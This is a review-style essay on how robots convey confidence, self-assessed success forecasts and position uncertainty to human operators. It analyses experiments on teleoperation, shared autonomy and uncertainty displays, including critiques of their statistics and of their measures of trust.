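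A changing signal may also add less when people already know the system's average accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin found that showing a model's confidence as a percentage had limited effects on reliance when people also knew its overall accuracy, according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*. The trend display still helped the icing pilots, whose point of comparison was a similar average. They could check the advice against how the aircraft responded and adjust their actions, whereas a person judging a single prediction often cannot revise the decision.

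*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a prototype display for pilots supervising an aircraft that dogfights by itself. The display included the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which proved difficult to compute. The software also reassessed the situation several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow, and Taylor concludes that designers must slow such updates down.

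Slowing down the changes in a confidence display delays its warning. Suppose a robot updates its confidence ten times a second and the display moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. If the robot's confidence suddenly falls from 90% to 30%, the displayed figure takes 0.7 seconds to drop below 60% if the fraction is a tenth, and 3.5 seconds if it is a fiftieth. The slower display would be much easier to read, but it would use up half of the 7 seconds that Kunze and colleagues' drivers had to avoid the stopped vehicle.

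## What happened when remotely driven robots showed their confidence?

At first, operators on the slalom course could judge the robot only by its mistakes. Desai and colleagues then added an on-screen signal showing how confident the robot was, and reported the results in the 2013 paper that introduced the trust question every 25 seconds. Operators with the signal were better at dividing control between themselves and the robot, but they didn't trust the robot any more than operators without the signal did.

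### The signal on the screen

The signal had three levels, which the team's chapter in Mittu and colleagues lists as low confidence, medium confidence and, at the highest level, working as intended. Yanco reports that 16 operators drove with the signal. Eight saw semantic indicators, whose appearance conveys their meaning, and eight saw non-semantic ones, whose meaning people have to learn. A frowning face would be semantic, and a plain blue square non-semantic. Another 12 operators drove without any signal.

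The researchers scripted the robot's mistakes, so they must have scripted its confidence too. If the two scripts matched closely, operators had a much better warning than the failure predictors described earlier could give them. Like the icing experiment, this one shows what people can do with a good signal. A robot that has to estimate its own confidence might help them less.

Even without the signal, operators could in principle have caught every mistake by comparing the direction on the screen with the label on the box. The signal added a hint about when to check.

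### Better timing and a higher workload

Operators given the robot's confidence signal made fewer wrong turns, hit fewer objects and finished faster. They also rated their own performance higher. But they switched modes more often and reported a higher workload.

Wrong turns and collisions both fell, which suggests that operators chose better moments to switch between manual and autonomous driving, although they may also have steered more carefully. Collisions happened only while operators were steering, because obstacle avoidance kept the robot from hitting anything on the course in the fully autonomous mode. The robot's misreadings caused the most trouble when it was driving itself. If operators had only driven by hand more, they would probably have made fewer wrong turns but hit more objects, and using autonomy more would probably have done the reverse.

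Operators needed some extra switching to follow the robot's reliability. If the robot is unreliable only in the middle of a run, following its reliability perfectly takes two switches, one out of the autonomous mode and one back. But the team describes operators as switching aggressively when the robot's confidence changed, and suspects that this added to their workload, along with the effort of reading the signal.

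Yanco advises giving operators feedback only when the robot is failing. The chapter similarly recommends showing only what is essential for immediate operation. This experiment did not test a failure-only signal, so the advice is a judgement based on the higher workload, though other researchers have since tested the idea. One possible drawback is that operators also need to know when they can hand control back. The "working as intended" level gave them that information, while a failure-only signal would have to convey it by disappearing.

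### Could age explain the results?

Operators without the signal were much older on average (37.4 years) than those with it (22.2 years). The team ran the two groups as separate experiments and compared them afterwards, so random assignment did not even out such differences.

The age difference matters because older operators in the team's experiments switched modes less and, according to the chapter, are more likely to divide control badly and perform poorly. The younger group might therefore have switched more and done better on the course even without a signal. Age is less likely to explain the higher workload, because the team believes that younger people manage workload better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the signal raised workload than that it increased switching or improved performance.

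Another experiment in the series raises a different question about the benefit. The researchers made the driving easier and left out the confidence signal. The results were strikingly similar:

| Compared with the ordinary course | Confidence signal added | Driving made easier |
|---|---|---|
| Control allocation | Better | Better |
| Wrong turns and collisions | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time to finish | Shorter | Shorter |
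| Mode switches | More | More |
| Workload | Higher | No lower |
| Trust in the robot | No higher | No different |

The team had expected operators to use autonomy less when driving was easy, and to divide control less well as a result. The team suspects instead that easier driving left operators more attention for supervising the robot, and that this extra supervision used up the effort saved on driving.

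If that is right, operators on the ordinary course mainly lacked the attention to check the robot's reading against the label. A confidence signal would then help by directing their attention, and might add little when they have time to check everything. The signal could be more valuable where there is no label to check, because the robot's confidence might be the only warning. An experiment that also gave some operators both the signal and easier driving would show whether the benefits overlap.

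### Did the signal improve trust?

Desai and colleagues write that feedback "alters allocation strategies independent of trust". But the lack of a difference in trust is weak evidence that feedback had no effect on it. With groups of 12 and 16, the average trust ratings would have to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A standard deviation measures how much individual operators' ratings vary. A moderate rise or fall in trust could therefore easily have gone undetected. The comparison between the two kinds of indicator had only eight people in each group, so the difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

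One of the team's two explanations for why trust did not rise is that the signal didn't show why the robot made mistakes. They suggest that operators would have better understood the drops in confidence if they had been told that the robot can't read labels accurately from certain angles. They expect such an explanation to have a lasting effect on behaviour, whereas a confidence signal has a temporary one. In this experiment, though, any such explanation would have been made up, because the robot was not reading the labels at all.

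The other explanation is that the signal could only indicate a problem or confirm that everything was normal, so nothing on the screen could show operators that the robot was doing better than they expected. Warnings might have lowered trust while the higher self-ratings raised it, since Desai and colleagues had found in 2012 that operators tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. The two effects might then have cancelled out.

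People do expect warnings to affect their trust. In a survey in the same chapter, 355 respondents rated how much 28 factors would influence their trust in a self-driving car, and error or problem indicators came fourth. But the survey did not ask whether each factor would raise or lower trust, and some respondents may have rated indicators highly because a warning would help them judge when not to trust the car.

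The project's final report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced by Grantome, seems to contradict the 2013 result. One discovery it lists is that status feedback "can improve trust of a robot system but increases operator workload". The report doesn't name the experiment behind this claim, and the project produced 19 papers, so it could come from another study. But the higher workload matches the 2013 experiment. The next discovery on the list, that operators trust a robot more when they have a poorer sense of its surroundings, also comes from the slalom course.

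The most likely explanation is that "improve" is a loose summary or means something other than "increase". The project's stated aim was an appropriate level of trust, and trust can become more appropriate without becoming higher on average. Suppose that a robot is reliable for two-thirds of a run and unreliable for the rest, and that two operators rate their trust from 0 to 10:

| | Reliable two-thirds | Unreliable third | Average |
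|---|---|---|---|
| Without the signal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| With the signal | 7.5 | 3 | 6 |

The second operator's trust follows the robot's performance, and this operator has a much better idea of when to take over. Comparing the two operators' average trust, or the area under their trust curves, would not show this difference.

*Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013), a two-page paper, addresses this problem by proposing measures of how closely a person's trust follows a robot's performance from moment to moment, so that a robot could detect trust that is too high or too low. Such a measure would distinguish the two operators in the table. *Feedback Methods in HRI* (Agrawal and Yanco, 2018), also two pages long, examines how the method of feedback affects moment-to-moment trust and workload, the two outcomes that had diverged in 2013.

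### Showing which object the robot thinks the person wants

A more recent experiment avoids the age problem because each person used every version of the display. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people moved objects with a robot arm under shared autonomy. The robot used camera images and the person's joystick movements to infer which object the person wanted, then helped to reach it.

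The system combined the two sets of commands as

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command,

where α is between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence in its guess. Suppose that α is 0.7 and the person pushes right at full speed towards a cup, while the robot steers left at full speed towards a bottle. The arm moves left at 40% of full speed (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4). Without a display, the person has to work out from this movement whether the robot has guessed the wrong object.

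Belsare and colleagues tested four displays:

- sparse visual: a box on the screen around the object the robot thinks the person wants
- rich visual: a box around every candidate, with its name and a confidence score, coloured from red for low confidence to green for high
- sparse auditory: a voice that names the object whenever the robot changes its guess
- rich auditory: a voice that names every candidate with a confidence above 40%, along with the figure

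Only the rich displays included confidence, and it was the robot's confidence in its estimate of what the person wanted. A robot could assign a 95% probability to someone wanting the bottle and still knock it over. The study therefore doesn't test whether people take over at better times when a robot shows low confidence in its own ability.

Participants also worked with the same system without a display, and with the joystick alone. In one task, they put bottles of sports drink and mustard on the right shelves. In the other, they sorted three items from a more cluttered table into recycling bins.

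All four displays increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the person's goal and reduced the number of times the robot changed its guess. The four displays did not differ significantly on either measure, so the confidence scores brought no detectable benefit beyond showing or naming the object. This makes sense, because a person who sees a box around the wrong object already knows to push the joystick more clearly towards the right one, whether the robot's confidence is 55% or 80%.

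Belsare and colleagues treat changes in the robot's guess as a measure of how often people had to correct it. This measure is indirect because a guess can change without a deliberate correction. Neither measure shows how quickly or successfully people finished the tasks. But the researchers used the same robot software in all versions, so the improvement must have come from how people used the joystick.

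Trust changed less consistently. On a seven-point scale, the sparse visual display raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 in the sorting task and from 4.40 to 5.28 in the shelving task. The increase in the sorting task was the only statistically significant one over the version without a display. But the two increases, 0.96 and 0.88, are almost the same size, so they are poor evidence for Belsare and colleagues' conclusion that the effect on trust depends on the task as well as the display.

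After finishing both tasks, participants also reported more trust and better understanding with visual displays than with auditory ones. The question asked whether they had trusted the robot more when it gave each kind of feedback, which invites people to compare the displays and may partly reflect which one they liked. Their preferences for particular versions depended more clearly on the task:

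| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Robot assistance without a display | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse auditory | 12% | 16% |
| Rich auditory | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

Most people liked the confidence scores when there was little on the table. One participant said the numbers had helped them understand the robot's thinking while shelving, but that they hadn't looked at them while sorting. This is a problem for designers because the robot's confidence is more relevant when the table is cluttered and there are more objects to confuse, but people then have the least attention for it. Spoken scores were especially unpopular because the voice interrupted people, whereas they could look at the screen when they chose. One participant found the voice too distracting to concentrate on the task.

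### Why behaviour can change when trust does not

One reason is that reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the only predictor of reliance on automation was the difference between trust and self-confidence. On the slalom course, operators with the signal rated their own performance higher. If this made them more confident at the controls, they would have had more reason to take over from the robot, even though they trusted it as much as before.

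*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) provides some evidence for this, though its indicators described the scene around a remote robot rather than the robot's confidence. With these indicators, operators changed the robot's level of autonomy faster when the situation changed and trusted their own understanding of the scene more.

The indicators also changed how operators with low trust in the system behaved. Without the indicators, these operators switched modes often, which the researchers suggest may have been noisy decision-making. With the indicators on, they strongly preferred to drive the robot themselves. Low trust apparently led to a clear choice only when operators felt able to drive. The number of mode switches had little connection with trust once the indicators were on, although trust still affected which mode people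 chose.

Greater self-confidence can explain why operators drive by hand more, but not why they take over at better moments. To time this better, they have to expect the robot to perform differently at one box than at the next. They can do so without changing their general opinion of the robot.

Stated trust and trust inferred from behaviour can move in opposite directions. In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (2021), people marked out zones that a robot had to stay out of, and some of them then saw feedback on the zones. The researchers treated larger zones as a sign of less trust. When people marked the zones physically, feedback raised their stated trust from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the zones averaged 1.45 square metres with feedback and 0.93 without. People may have felt better about the robot because they could see that it would keep its distance, in which case the larger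 zones were a reason for their trust and not a sign of distrust.

On the slalom course, the 25-second prompt asked operators how their trust had changed, not how likely the robot was to pass the next box correctly. An operator who saw the confidence signal drop and took the controls could truthfully answer "stayed the same", because the signal had warned of a coming mistake.

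## Does it help when a robot predicts its own success before or during a task?

The confidence signal on the slalom course changed while the robot was driving, so it could only help operators decide when to take over. A robot can also forecast its success before it sets off, so that the operator can decide whether to send it or plan to drive part of the route by hand. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project description *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)* states that delegating a task within a team requires each member to understand the objectives, estimate whether the task is feasible, and give a reason for accepting or refusing it.

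A prediction made before a task can go out of date. If someone later leaves a pallet in the corridor, the robot's chances of success drop but the prediction stays the same. A live indicator can reflect the pallet, but only once the robot is on its way.

### Sending the robot or cancelling the task

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which the forecast could affect only the decision to delegate. They recruited 255 people online and showed them a series of maps from their delivery problem, in which a truck has to avoid a gang. Participants authorised or cancelled each delivery and could not take over the driving. The penalty was heavy if they authorised a delivery and the gang caught the truck, and light if they cancelled.

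Participants saw the robot truck's outcome score in words, its solver score, both or neither. Those who saw both completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly higher trust. Israelsen and colleagues regard the small size of the increase in trust as a sign that people's expectations were reasonable, since the truck often had a hard task. But average trust can't show whether people trusted the truck more on the maps where it was likely to succeed.

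### Forecasts for operators who can also take over

In the 2022 grid experiment by Conlon and colleagues, 155 participants, also recruited online, supervised a simulated robot on a grid about 30 squares long and 8 wide. They could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the task. Most of the map stayed dark until the robot had explored it. Driving into a crater ended the task. Debris pushed the robot onto a neighbouring square, but only under automatic control.

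The forecast appeared above the map as a sentence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." It used the five labels described earlier, from "very bad" to "very good." The researchers randomly assigned participants to see forecasts computed from simulations or labels picked at random. They also assigned each participant a robot that drove well or one that chose its moves at random about half the time. Everyone did another set of tasks without forecasts.

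Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a crash, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. For a route of 30 moves, roughly the length of the grid, the choices were therefore worth:

| What the participant does | Points if the robot reaches the goal | Points if it crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the robot in charge throughout | 5 | 0 |
| Drives 10 of the 30 moves | 4 | 0 |
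| Drives all 30 moves | 2 | 0 |
| Aborts at the start | 2 | 2 |

Leaving the robot in charge is better than aborting if its chance of success is above 40%. Driving the whole way by hand is never better than aborting. Driving 10 moves by hand is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than a quarter, for example from 60% to above 75%. A good forecast could therefore help people choose between these options.

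Participants failed significantly less often when they had computed forecasts than when they had none. They also aborted more often when the robot gave a forecast, so some of the decrease in failures may have come from giving up on hard tasks, which can be the right decision, rather than from getting more robots to the goal.

Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a value of 0.22 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. But the test result and number of tasks they report give a value of only about 0.15. Their test also treated the 904 tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, so the result looks more certain than it is.

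To measure who was in control, the researchers counted moves:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves).

If the robot makes 15 moves and the participant makes 5, the control proportion is 0.5. It is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. Conlon and colleagues treat the control proportion as an objective measure of trust, but it measures reliance.

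Participants drove the robot themselves more when the forecast was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". The forecast itself seems to have influenced them, not just the craters and debris that had also lowered the robot's score, because they also tended to follow randomly chosen labels unrelated to the terrain. An inaccurate forecast could therefore have misled them just as easily. Even when the forecast was "bad" or "very bad", participants left the robot in charge of some moves.

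Control proportion measures how much participants took over, so it doesn't show whether they drove the right moves. Conlon and colleagues note that it also assumes the robot's ability stays the same throughout the task.

Computed forecasts barely changed self-reported trust. They raised ratings of the robot's capability and reliability by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and neither increase was statistically significant. By comparison, ratings were at least one standard deviation higher for the robot that drove well than for the one that often moved at random. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have led people to rate the robot's driving but not the quality of its forecasts. In *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) report better performance and better-informed choices of autonomy level in an online navigation task, and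 also list increased trust. Given the results of the grid experiment, the change in who drove is better supported than the increase in trust.

### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

The forecasts in the grid experiment never changed during a task. A robot could update its forecast by repeating its simulations continuously, but this takes a lot of computing. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) introduces a method in which the robot repeats the simulations only when events stop matching its predictions.

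Before setting off, the robot simulates the drive ten times and stores where it expects to be at each moment. Once a second, it compares its real position with these predictions using the surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one that occurred. If the predicted position follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the robot is really at x, then

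surprise index = P(|Z| > |x − μ| / σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Despite the name, a low index means a big surprise. Suppose that σ is 1 metre. A robot that is 1 metre behind schedule has an index of 0.32, and one that is 2 metres behind has an index of 0.05. The robot calculates an index for each direction of movement and uses the lowest. If this is below a chosen threshold, it runs new simulations that include any obstacles it has detected, then reports a new forecast.

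The robot never updates its first forecast at a threshold of 0 and updates it at almost every step at a threshold of 1. In simulated drives past rough ground and a blocked path, higher thresholds made the forecasts more accurate but took more time. The position check took 0.003 seconds on average, while a new round of simulations took 46 seconds.

This delay could matter to an operator. Suppose a fallen box stops a robot travelling at 0.2 metres per second. With σ at 1 metre and a threshold of 0.05, the index takes about 10 seconds to fall low enough to trigger a reassessment. If the simulations then take 46 seconds, the new forecast arrives nearly a minute after the robot stopped. Detecting the box would not trigger the reassessment sooner, because the trigger depends only on the robot's position. For the same reason, a dirty lens would not trigger a reassessment as long as the robot kept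 to its schedule.

The robot also has to distinguish real trouble from small deviations. In tests with a physical robot, the index averaged 0.91 when the robot had information about sandbags on its route, 0.60 when it did not, and 0.26 when a box blocked its way. Single readings could be much lower than these averages, but a low threshold might still miss the effect of the sandbags.

Conlon and colleagues then demonstrated the method with a person supervising the robot. In each of ten runs, a cardboard box appeared in the robot's path and the robot stopped. It reassessed itself and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal on time. The supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control. The robot reassessed itself again and reported "very good confidence", so the supervisor let it finish the drive.

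The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the reports meant and what would happen. The robot had also stopped before it reported low confidence, so any operator watching the video could already have seen that it needed help. The second report may be more useful because, like the "working as intended" level on the slalom course, it showed the supervisor that the robot could continue alone.

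It is therefore still unknown whether event-triggered forecasts help ordinary operators. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, describes better decisions and lower workload only as hypothesized benefits. Israelsen and colleagues cite the 2024 work as a human-participant study with results similar to theirs, but its only test with a person was the ten demonstration runs. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study in which 21 people did other tasks while working with a physical robot that updated its forecasts. This is a much better test, but the description gives no results.

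### What people make of a robot's success rate

Many developers of robot foundation models report performance as a success rate, such as 4 successes in 5 attempts. Someone deciding whether to give a robot a household task could use this rate as a forecast. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what people without robotics expertise understand from such figures. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or repeatedly failed checks on whether they had read the information.

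Participants considered 16 tasks for a robot arm, such as closing an oven door or putting a carrot on a plate. For each task, they saw a different combination of four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate on the task
- its estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its real success rate on a similar task
- how it had really failed on the similar task

One task came with all four, and another came with none. The "estimates" were the real results for the requested task, so they were more accurate than most robots' own estimates would be. After answering questions about the robot, participants watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random according to the real success rate, so a participant considering a task with an 80% rate had an 80% chance of seeing a success.

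Most participants found each of the four kinds of information useful: 84% agreed that the real success rate on a similar task was useful, 79% the estimated success rate, 71% real failures on the similar task and 63% estimated failures. Each kind also made people feel better informed. Higher success rates made them more comfortable with the robot, but descriptions of failures did not. Those descriptions can still be useful, since learning that a robot may drop a vase should make people more careful.

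Only the estimated success rate helped people predict what the robot would do. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. The real success rates averaged 66%, so they would have been right more often by always predicting success. By predicting success whenever the rate was above 50%, they would have been right about 76% of the time.

Participants may have understood the figures better than this suggests. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from whether people agreed that they were confident in the robot, rather than asking for a yes-or-no prediction. They counted agreement as predicting success and any other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure. A person who thinks a robot has a 70% chance of success might reasonably choose "neutral".

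When participants expressed the highest confidence in the robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. This is the clearest sign that they misread the figures, and Sheidlower and colleagues see it as possible miscalibration because the robot would still fail about one time in four. But only one of the 16 tasks had a success rate above 80%, so participants may have used the top of the scale for the best robots they saw, even if they didn't believe those robots would almost always succeed. Asking participants to estimate the probability of success would have shown which explanation was right.

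### Why a rate from a similar task may not carry over

People rated the success rate on a similar task highly, but it was a poor guide to the task they were considering. Three members of the research group had chosen the most similar task for each of the 16, based on the skills the robot needed. Some pairs had very different success rates:

| Requested task | Successes | Most similar task | Successes |
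|---|---|---|---|
| Put a soup can in the refrigerator | 4 of 5 | Put a tea bottle in the refrigerator door | 1 of 5 |
| Close an oven door | 4 of 5 | Push down a toaster lever | 1 of 5 |
| Move a salt shaker onto a plate | 9 of 12 | Put a carrot on a plate | 4 of 10 |
| Move a banana from the stove to the sink | 4 of 5 | Move a banana from the sink to the stove | 4 of 5 |

Across all 16 tasks, the similar task's rate differed from the requested task's by an average of 30 percentage points. The average rate of the other 15 tasks would have been a better forecast, with an average error of about 20 points. Participants couldn't make this comparison while judging the robot, and 19 of them said their use of the real data depended on how similar the tasks were.

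A robot can fail at two similar-looking tasks for different reasons. The robot grasped the soup can but stopped before putting it away. It tried to pick up something else instead of the tea bottle. Success with the can would show that the robot can grasp and carry similar objects, but not that it can recognise a bottle.

In 9 of the 16 pairs, the similar task's result also came from a different model on a different robot arm. A user who compares published results could easily make the same mistake, and a rate from another robot is even less useful for predicting how the one in their kitchen will perform.

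Chance may explain some of the differences, because 11 of the 16 success rates came from only five attempts each. If a robot had a 50% chance of success at each of two tasks and tried each one five times, its success counts would differ by three or more about 11% of the time. The true gap between the can and the bottle may therefore be much smaller than the measured one.

### What a usable forecast has to specify

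*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) defines self-assessment as predicting, estimating or measuring how well a robot can do a task in a given context and environment. An operator therefore needs to know which task and conditions a prediction covers and what counts as success.

The task description has to include who will be driving. The forecasts in the grid experiment applied only to automatic control. If an operator drives past the craters and then hands back control, the robot's chance of finishing may be much higher than originally forecast. This is why the supervisor in the 2024 demonstration needed a new forecast after driving around the box.

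A robot's prediction needs a clear definition of success because a small change in the definition can greatly change the predicted chance. In one experiment, Conlon and colleagues defined success as reaching the goal within 60 seconds of driving. Suppose a robot takes 55 seconds in four of its ten simulated runs and 65 seconds in the other six. Its predicted chance of success is 40% with a 60-second limit, but 100% with a 70-second limit. An operator who only cares whether the robot arrives could see the 40% and cancel the task, even though the robot reached the goal in every simulated run.

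A success rate can also leave out the harm a failure might do. Sheidlower and colleagues ran a second study in which 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. One participant worried about a can falling on their ceramic tile floor, and another wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone. The take-over rule depends on that harm as well as on the chance of success, so a robot that fails by leaving a can on the table needs less supervision than one that fails equally often by dropping it.

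Stating the conditions a forecast depends on can help an operator notice when it has gone out of date. For example, a robot might have a 95% chance of getting through a clear corridor and a 20% chance if there is a pallet in the way. If pallets block the corridor one time in ten, its overall chance is 87.5%. When a pallet appears on the camera, an operator who knows the two separate chances can take over at once, while one who knows only the overall chance has to wait for a new forecast.

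A forecast can also identify where the robot is likely to fail. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) describes a robot that simulates a task and reports its likelihood of success and the most probable failure location. With this information, participants in the grid experiment would have known which ten moves were most worth making by hand, instead of knowing only from a label of "bad" that the robot might need help somewhere on the route.

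## How can a robot show what it cannot see and where it may be?

Predicting where a robot is likely to fail is useful only if the operator can find that place on a map, and the robot's own position on the map may be uncertain. The factory inspection robot's position estimate may be off by half a metre. The robot may detect an object but be unable to determine how far away it is or whether it is a crate. It may be unable to predict whether its wheels will grip the oily floor ahead. It also has blind areas, and areas that it scanned a minute ago but has since turned away from.

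These uncertainties are connected because a robot usually places objects on the map by measuring from itself. If its estimated position is half a metre too far left, every crate it detects will also appear half a metre too far left. A heading error of 5 degrees shifts a crate 10 metres away by almost 0.9 metres on the map, even if the robot's estimated position is correct.

### From a position estimate to an ellipse

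Localisation software usually produces a best estimate of the robot's position and a covariance matrix, a small table of numbers describing how large the errors are likely to be and in which directions. From the matrix, the software works out the directions of greatest and least uncertainty, which become the axes of an ellipse. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an ellipse that extends k standard deviations along each axis contains the robot's true position with probability

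P = 1 − e^(−k²/2).

For P = 0.95, k is √(−2 ln 0.05), or about 2.45. With standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 0.2 metres along its axes, the 95% ellipse extends 1.22 metres and 0.49 metres from its centre. About two standard deviations are enough to cover 95% of errors along a single line, but on a map, an ellipse drawn at two standard deviations contains the robot only 86% of the time.

Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres wide and approaching a doorway 1 metre wide, with the long axis of the ellipse pointing through the door. The ellipse shows where the robot's centre may be, and the centre can be only 0.2 metres from the middle of the doorway before one side of the robot hits a post. The operator might still conclude that the robot will fit, because the ellipse is 0.98 metres wide and just fits between the posts on the map. If the robot aims for the middle of the doorway and steers only by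 its estimated position, it has a 68% chance of getting through. If the same ellipse lies across the doorway instead, the chance is 31%.

A display could prevent this mistake by showing the band in which the robot's sides might lie. With the ellipse pointing through the door, the band would be about 1.4 metres wide, which is obviously too wide for the doorway.

The operator can conclude that the robot should not go through the doorway on its map position alone, but it won't necessarily crash if it does. If its laser detects the door frame, the robot can steer by the frame without an exact position in the building. The operator could stop the robot and wait for a better position estimate, or drive it through using the camera.

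An ellipse can also show only one most likely place. In a corridor with two identical doors 4 metres apart, the robot might have a 60% chance of being at the first and a 40% chance of being at the second. A large ellipse centred on the weighted average of these positions would have its centre 1.6 metres from the first door, by a stretch of wall where the robot certainly isn't. Marking both doors with their probabilities would be much less misleading.

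### Can people read rings, blurs and overlays?

In *Where Are You?*, Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues tested how people interpret uncertain positions on phone-style maps, in two experiments with 85 and 52 students. The maps showed uncertainty as either a circle with a clear edge or a spot that faded outwards, and participants clicked where they thought they were. The circles had a radius of two standard deviations. Hegarty and colleagues call them 95% regions, but in two dimensions they contain the true position about 86% of the time. This discrepancy shouldn't have affected the results, because participants learned only that a larger symbol meant more uncertainty.

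When the map showed one symbol, most people chose its centre. The centre is the best single guess, but choosing it doesn't show whether they would have allowed for being somewhere else.

A harder task showed two symbols, supposedly from two phones in the same place. The best way to combine two independent estimates gives the first a weight of

w₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. If a robot's laser locates it with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and its wheel sensors with one of 0.6 metres, the laser should get 69% of the weight. Nearly half of the participants chose a point between the two symbols but closer to the more certain one, although only five people came close to the correct weights. Another 23% chose the middle and ignored the uncertainty.

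The symbols for the two location estimates never overlapped. Hegarty and colleagues point out that estimates so far apart would normally refer to different places, in which case combining them makes no sense. If a robot appears to be in two separate rooms, its operator should suspect that one sensor has failed rather than assume the robot is at the midpoint, which could be inside a wall.

In the second experiment, in which everyone saw both kinds of symbol, people's answers were more consistent with circles for two symbols and with faded spots for one. Answers for two symbols varied by about 13 pixels with circles and 23 with faded spots, on a map 800 pixels wide. Answers for one symbol varied by 14 pixels with circles and 9 with faded spots. The dark centre of a faded spot is easy to find, but the spot has no edge, so it is hard to judge which of two spots is larger.

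Blurring can also show uncertainty about what an object is. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) used degraded or blended icons for radar contacts that might be hostile or friendly. Participants in their first study could sort and rank the icons by uncertainty. On a robot's map, though, an operator might think a blurred crate means that its position is uncertain or that the camera is out of focus.

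How finely a display divides probabilities may matter more than its format. *Displaying uncertainty* reports three experiments in which people saw probabilistic information about stocks they could buy, shown as blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. Format made little difference, but people did better when the display used finer steps. A display with only "certain" and "uncertain" icons would show a robot's operator the same icon for a 55% and a 90% chance that an object is a crate.

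Augmented reality, which draws graphics over a person's view of the real world, can also mark the limits of what a robot sees. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) tested four ways of doing this with 41 people on an assembly task. One deepened the robot's eye sockets, one added blocks beside its eyes, one extended those blocks from the eyes to the table, and one placed blocks directly on the table. People took longer to interpret the blocks placed directly on the table but judged the robot's field of view most accurately with them. This is probably because someone looking at the robot's eyes still has to work out which parts of the table are out of view. An operator's map could similarly shade the floor that the robot's sensors don't cover.

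### Do people act better with these displays?

Andre and Cutler (1998), in *Displaying Uncertainty in Advanced Navigation Systems*, noted that few human factors studies had examined how to show users that information was uncertain. They ran two initial studies to demonstrate that showing uncertainty was useful and to find the best way to depict its different levels. They concluded that the value of future navigation displays would depend on how well designers presented uncertainty.

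Finger and Bisantz's second study tested decisions as well as understanding. Participants identified contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly, using blurred icons, ordinary icons with numeric probabilities, or blurred icons with numeric probabilities. Those with only blurred icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest. This is evidence that blurred icons can replace numbers. Because every version showed the uncertainty, the study can't show whether blurred icons or numbers are better than an ordinary icon alone.

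*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) tested a decision with a clear right and wrong outcome. Submarines usually locate other vessels by listening, which gives a direction but not a distance. Fifteen naval officers used a simulator to decide when a vessel's estimated position was good enough to hit it with a torpedo. One display listed the possible solutions for the vessel's position in a table, and the other drew them on maps and plots.

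The officers scored hits 80% of the time with the drawn display and 62% with the table. Only officers who didn't teach the skills needed for the task improved. They reached 75% with the drawn display, close to the experts' overall 84%. Kirschenbaum and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower mental effort, because a person reading a table has to picture the positions. They hypothesize more broadly that a display should have the same form as the problem. They cite an earlier experiment on predicting when a ship would arrive, in which an animation helped in the hardest conditions but spatial and numeric displays did not.

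This evidence is weaker than it looks. The drawn display showed every possible solution while the table listed only the most likely ones, so the extra information may have helped people. The statistics are also puzzling, because fifteen officers with one run on each display make 30 runs, but the paper reports 37 hits and misses. With either total, a difference between 80% and 62% could easily be due to chance, and the reported test statistic is several times larger than these figures would give.

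Robot studies that measured collisions have mostly tested displays of distance rather than uncertainty. *In-Device Feedback in Immersive Head-Mounted Displays for Distance Perception During Teleoperation* (2022) added lights or vibration to a headset to help people judge distances while driving a remote vehicle. Either cue reduced collisions in four driving tasks, but using both was no better than using one. Vibration can therefore change how people drive while leaving the screen free for other information.

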